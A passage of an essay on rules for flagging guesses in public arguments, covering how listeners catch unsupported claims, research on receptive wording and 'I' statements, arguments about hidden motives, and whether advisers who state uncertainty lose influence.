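The number of guesses that get noticed depends on who does the noticing. Suppose, with invented figures, that speakers make 100 guesses in an argument and flag 38 of them, close to the resident's three in eight. Under a rule that relies on speakers, the other 62 pass as facts. If listeners may ask for grounds and they catch 60% of those 62, that adds about 37, for a total of about 75. If the listeners are on the speaker's side and catch only 20%, that adds about 12, for a total of about 50.

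| Who is listening | Speakers flag | Listeners catch | Nobody catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody may ask | 38 | 0 | 62 |
| A mixed audience (60%) | 38 | 37 | 25 |
| The speaker's allies (20%) | 38 | 12 | 50 |
| Allies, plus one opponent who catches half of what they miss | 38 | 37 | 25 |

Listeners can catch guesses as a group even if each of them usually misses them. If ten neighbours each had a 9% chance of catching a given guess, and their lapses were unrelated, at least one of them would catch it 61% of the time. Allies' lapses are related, because allies tend to believe the same things and so let the same guesses through. Mettler and Mondak's better-informed respondents made about as many partisan mistakes as the rest, so well-informed allies may not catch many more guesses than other allies do.

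Guesses are therefore most likely to go unnoticed in a campaign committee or a like-minded forum, and asking members to be more careful helps little. If a rule raised the share that speakers flag from 38 to 50, the total in the friendly room would rise only from about 50 to 60. Adding one opponent raises it more, as the last row shows. A committee can appoint a member to act as the opponent, but someone who shares the others' beliefs will probably notice less than someone who wants them to be wrong. The group can't rely on bets either, since nobody in it will take the other side. It can still record its forecasts, because a result such as the number of empty shopfronts doesn't depend on who counts them.

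Listeners will also question things that the speaker knows. At the resident's rate of 12 well-founded claims to 8 guesses, a speaker who makes 100 guesses also makes 150 well-founded claims. If listeners question a tenth of the well-founded claims, they ask 15 needless questions, each of which takes a sentence to answer. If a chairman enforcing a ban wrongly stopped those 15 claims, the meeting would lose the information in them.

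Software has no stake in what happens on the street, so it could act as the outsider in a friendly room. Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025), in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, had the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo label 61,514 claims as stated facts or opinions. They checked 50 labels by hand and found 2 errors (4%), though with so small a sample the true rate could be above 10%. Judging whether the claims were true was harder. GPT-4o, the most accurate of the five models they tested, was right 73% of the time and declined to judge 43% of the claims. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, looked at 344 cases in which models disagreed with the recorded answer on whether a document supported a statement. Pairs of human annotators at first agreed with each other on only 52.4% of these cases, so people don't always agree on what the correct answer is. Models also have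 trouble recognizing when they are guessing. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, found that a model's confidence ranked a true claim above a false one about 54% of the time on one test, where chance is 50%, and about 67% after training. Newer models probably do better than most of these. But labeling the resident's remark as a claim about a motive doesn't show what evidence she has, so a program would still have to ask her.

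### What careful wording does to a conversation

A rule can also change how people treat each other. The best-studied kind of careful wording is conversational receptiveness, or using language that shows a willingness to engage with opposing views. Yeomans, Minson and colleagues (2020), in *Conversational receptiveness*, trained an algorithm to recognise it. Government executives whom the algorithm or their partners rated as more receptive in policy arguments made a better impression as teammates and advisers, but the executives' ratings of their own receptiveness did not predict this. People apparently can't tell how receptive they sound, much as they can't tell how biased they are.

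*Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties and bridges ideological conflict*, a later paper, tested whether opponents respond to receptiveness in kind or take advantage of it. The researchers briefly trained 354 American liberals and conservatives to use receptive phrases and offered $50 prizes for the 20 most receptive messages. Another 375 had no such training. Both groups then answered an argument from the other political side, and 2,328 people from that side replied to them. The trained writers' messages were more receptive by 1.44 standard deviations, and the replies they received were more receptive by 0.31. On a common scale, the replies changed about a seventh as much as the writers' messages. Opponents therefore became slightly more receptive in return and, on average, didn't take advantage of the writers' receptiveness.

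Hedging adds little to the algorithm's receptiveness score. Phrases such as "I see your point" or "you are right" raised a text's score about six times as much as hedges such as "I think" or "maybe". "Only", "just" and "simply" lowered it slightly more than a hedge raised it, so the resident would gain as much by dropping "only" as by adding "I think". Reasoning words such as "because" made almost no difference. These weights reflect what readers saw as receptive in messages about policing and campus sexual assault. Even on those topics, two readers comparing the same pair of writers agreed on which was more receptive only about 61% of the time.

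"I" statements have a similar effect. In *I understand you feel that way, but I feel this way* (Rogers, Howieson and Neame, 2018), 253 students read about six conflicts, such as one over housework between Mike and his partner Lucy. The students rated how likely Lucy was to react defensively to eight possible openings. They expected less defensiveness from "I think you should help with the cleaning" than from "You should help with the cleaning". They expected the least when Mike also mentioned both points of view, saying he understood how tired she was after work but felt the arrangement was unfair. "I" made more difference in openings that mentioned someone's point of view (effect sizes of about 0.7) than in openings that mentioned nobody's (0.47). But the students were imagining Lucy's reaction, and since each of them saw all eight openings, the contrast may have exaggerated the differences.

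The best opening mentions Lucy's tiredness without mind-reading, because Lucy had already said that she was tired. The resident could likewise start with what the owner has said: "I understand that you're worried about your older customers, but I think the plan would help them." If she instead said, "I understand that you're worried about your takings," she would be making the same accusation more kindly.

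Evidence from real forums supports the same conclusion but is weaker, because nobody assigned people to write politely. Yeomans and colleagues found that Wikipedia editors who wrote more receptively drew fewer personal attacks from editors who disagreed with them. In two online courses on policy, students wrote more receptive comments under more receptive posts. Among students whose politics differed, the link shrank by almost half, from 0.11 to 0.06 on a standardised scale, once the researchers controlled for the topic and each student's usual style. A study reported in The Signpost (2023), Wikipedia's newspaper, graded replies in disputes on a scale from name-calling to refuting the central point. Disputes with lower-graded replies tended to end less constructively, though some recovered even after a personal attack.

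People who ask more questions, especially follow-up questions, also seem to be better liked. *It doesn't hurt to ask* (Huang, Yeomans and colleagues, 2017) found this in three studies of live conversations. But the people in these studies were getting to know each other, and "How do you know?" will sound less friendly in a quarrel.

None of these studies measured whether careful wording led to fewer unsupported claims. In the 2020 paper, messages that followed a recipe for receptiveness also seemed more persuasive. The recipe would work as well for a guess as for a fact, so a group that teaches only the wording may make its members' guesses easier to believe.

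### When the motive really is hidden

Some people hide their motives, and a rule that discourages others from saying so may protect them. Zack Davis argues in *Assume Bad Faith* (2023) that hiding motives is the norm. He uses "bad faith" to mean that someone's stated reasons aren't the real ones, whether or not the person means harm. A uniformed soldier who shoots at you is acting in good faith, but one who waves a white flag before shooting isn't. Davis includes motives that people hide from themselves, because a lie is most persuasive when the liar believes it.

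Davis's main evidence is that honest disagreements end quickly. If you think a concert is on Thursday and a friend who has just checked the website says Friday, you change your mind at once. He infers that when two people keep disagreeing for weeks, at least one of them wants something besides the right answer.

That inference is too strong. Readers replied that people may start from different assumptions, as the resident and her neighbour did when the same evidence left one 63% sure of the owner's greed and the other 30% sure. A commenter on *assume bad faith*, a post about the essay on another forum, pointed out that people also argue fiercely over pure hypotheticals and software engineering. Most of them seem to have nothing to hide.

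Davis's practical point holds however common hidden motives are. He imagines a factory owner who wants to build on a wetland and an environmental group that wants to stop him. The regulator can consider only the effect on birds, so both sides produce studies of whether the factory's gas upsets birds. Davis thinks the public would learn more about the gas if someone could say openly what each side wants. Similarly, if the council could consider only disabled access, the owner and the resident would both talk about older customers, whatever they really cared about.

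He recommends answering the arguments by default and raising motives only when the other person refuses to engage. Even then, he would have the accuser name a specific motive that the accused can disprove, such as protecting his takings, rather than just say "You're arguing in bad faith." An earlier LessWrong essay, *Bad intent is a disposition, not a feeling* (2017), adds that people must be free to point out in public when someone's behaviour systematically distorts a discussion.

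This is a good objection to a ban, but a weak one to a rule that lets listeners ask for grounds, because the resident can still accuse the owner if she can say what she saw. One reader also thought that Davis had left out the purpose of the advice to assume good faith. People in conflict tend to distrust each other more and more, and the advice interrupts this. The reader suggested that people can get the same benefit without believing anything false, by keeping in mind that they may have misread the other person. A neighbour who asks "How do you know?" might remind them of this.

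### Hedges as ritual and challenges as weapons

If a group requires hedges, its members may attach "I think" to everything. When the resident chose for herself, she hedged three guesses and one thing she knew, so 75% of her hedged claims were guesses. If a rule made her hedge all 20 of her claims, that share would fall to 40%, the share of guesses among all her claims, and her hedges would no longer help listeners tell which claims were guesses. A number is harder to add out of habit, because somebody can score it later. A source, such as "I read it in the land register", is even harder to add that way, because somebody can look it up immediately.

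Listeners can misuse the rule too. "Stop mind-reading" asserts that the speaker has no evidence, though it sounds like an appeal to a neutral standard, and the listener may not know whether she has any. She may have heard the owner say at the bus stop that he couldn't afford the closure. Wikipedia's essay *Assume the assumption of good faith* likewise warns editors not to conclude at first glance that someone is assuming bad faith. Asking "How do you know?" asserts nothing and lets her share any evidence she has with the meeting.

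An opponent can still wear a speaker down by questioning every sentence. If listeners questioned 37 of the resident's unflagged guesses and 40% of her 150 well-founded claims, 60 of their 97 questions would be needless. They would also mostly question the side they dislike. Three limits would help: each claim gets one question, "I'm guessing" counts as a full answer, and the chairman protects speakers on both sides equally. The second matters most, because people will hide their guesses if admitting to one means losing the argument.

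### Whether careful speakers lose

Speakers may fear losing to a rival who sounds certain. Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, ran 11 studies with 4,806 people, most of whom received advice about sports results and could earn money for predicting well. People rated advisers who began "I am not sure, but" worse than those who sounded confident. But they didn't mark advisers down for giving a range, saying that one team was "more likely" to win, or giving a probability. According to an economist's blog post about the research, *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), people rated "There is a 57% chance that the Chicago Cubs will win the game" above the flat "The Chicago Cubs will win the game", but rated "will probably win" below the flat statement. The post also reports that when one adviser gave an approximate chance and the other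 made a flat prediction, more than 80% of people chose the one who gave the chance.

Listeners seem to punish speakers for saying "I am not sure," which describes the speaker, but accept "a 57% chance," which describes the game, even though both admit that the outcome is uncertain. So a rule that makes people say they are unsure will hurt them more than a rule that makes them state odds.

When researchers measure whether people follow advice, stating odds helps only slightly. In *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023), 17,615 people made their own predictions and then saw an adviser's best guess. In the sports studies, those who also saw a range around the guess, such as a 75% chance of between 30 and 60 points, were about 3 percentage points more likely to choose the adviser's guess over their own. The difference was in the same direction in nine of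 the ten sports studies and statistically significant in five. This is good evidence that careful speakers needn't lose influence by giving a range, but only a weak reason to expect them to gain any.

Advice about baseball is an easy case, though, because everyone knows that games are uncertain and the advisers had no stake in the result. People also viewed figures such as 73% or 85% more favourably than figures close to 50%, according to INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine. The resident could say that there is a 70% chance of the shops closing without sounding weak. But if she gave her honest estimate of a 40% chance that the car park is the owner's main reason, she would probably sound weak next to a neighbour who said flatly that it was.

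Gaertig and Simmons also cite earlier experiments in which people preferred overconfident advisers to well-calibrated ones, at least when they couldn't easily find out who had been right. Listeners at a public meeting usually can't easily find out either. A council could give them that information by recording forecasts in its minutes and reading out the old ones before each debate, though the first results on the shops would come two years after the vote.
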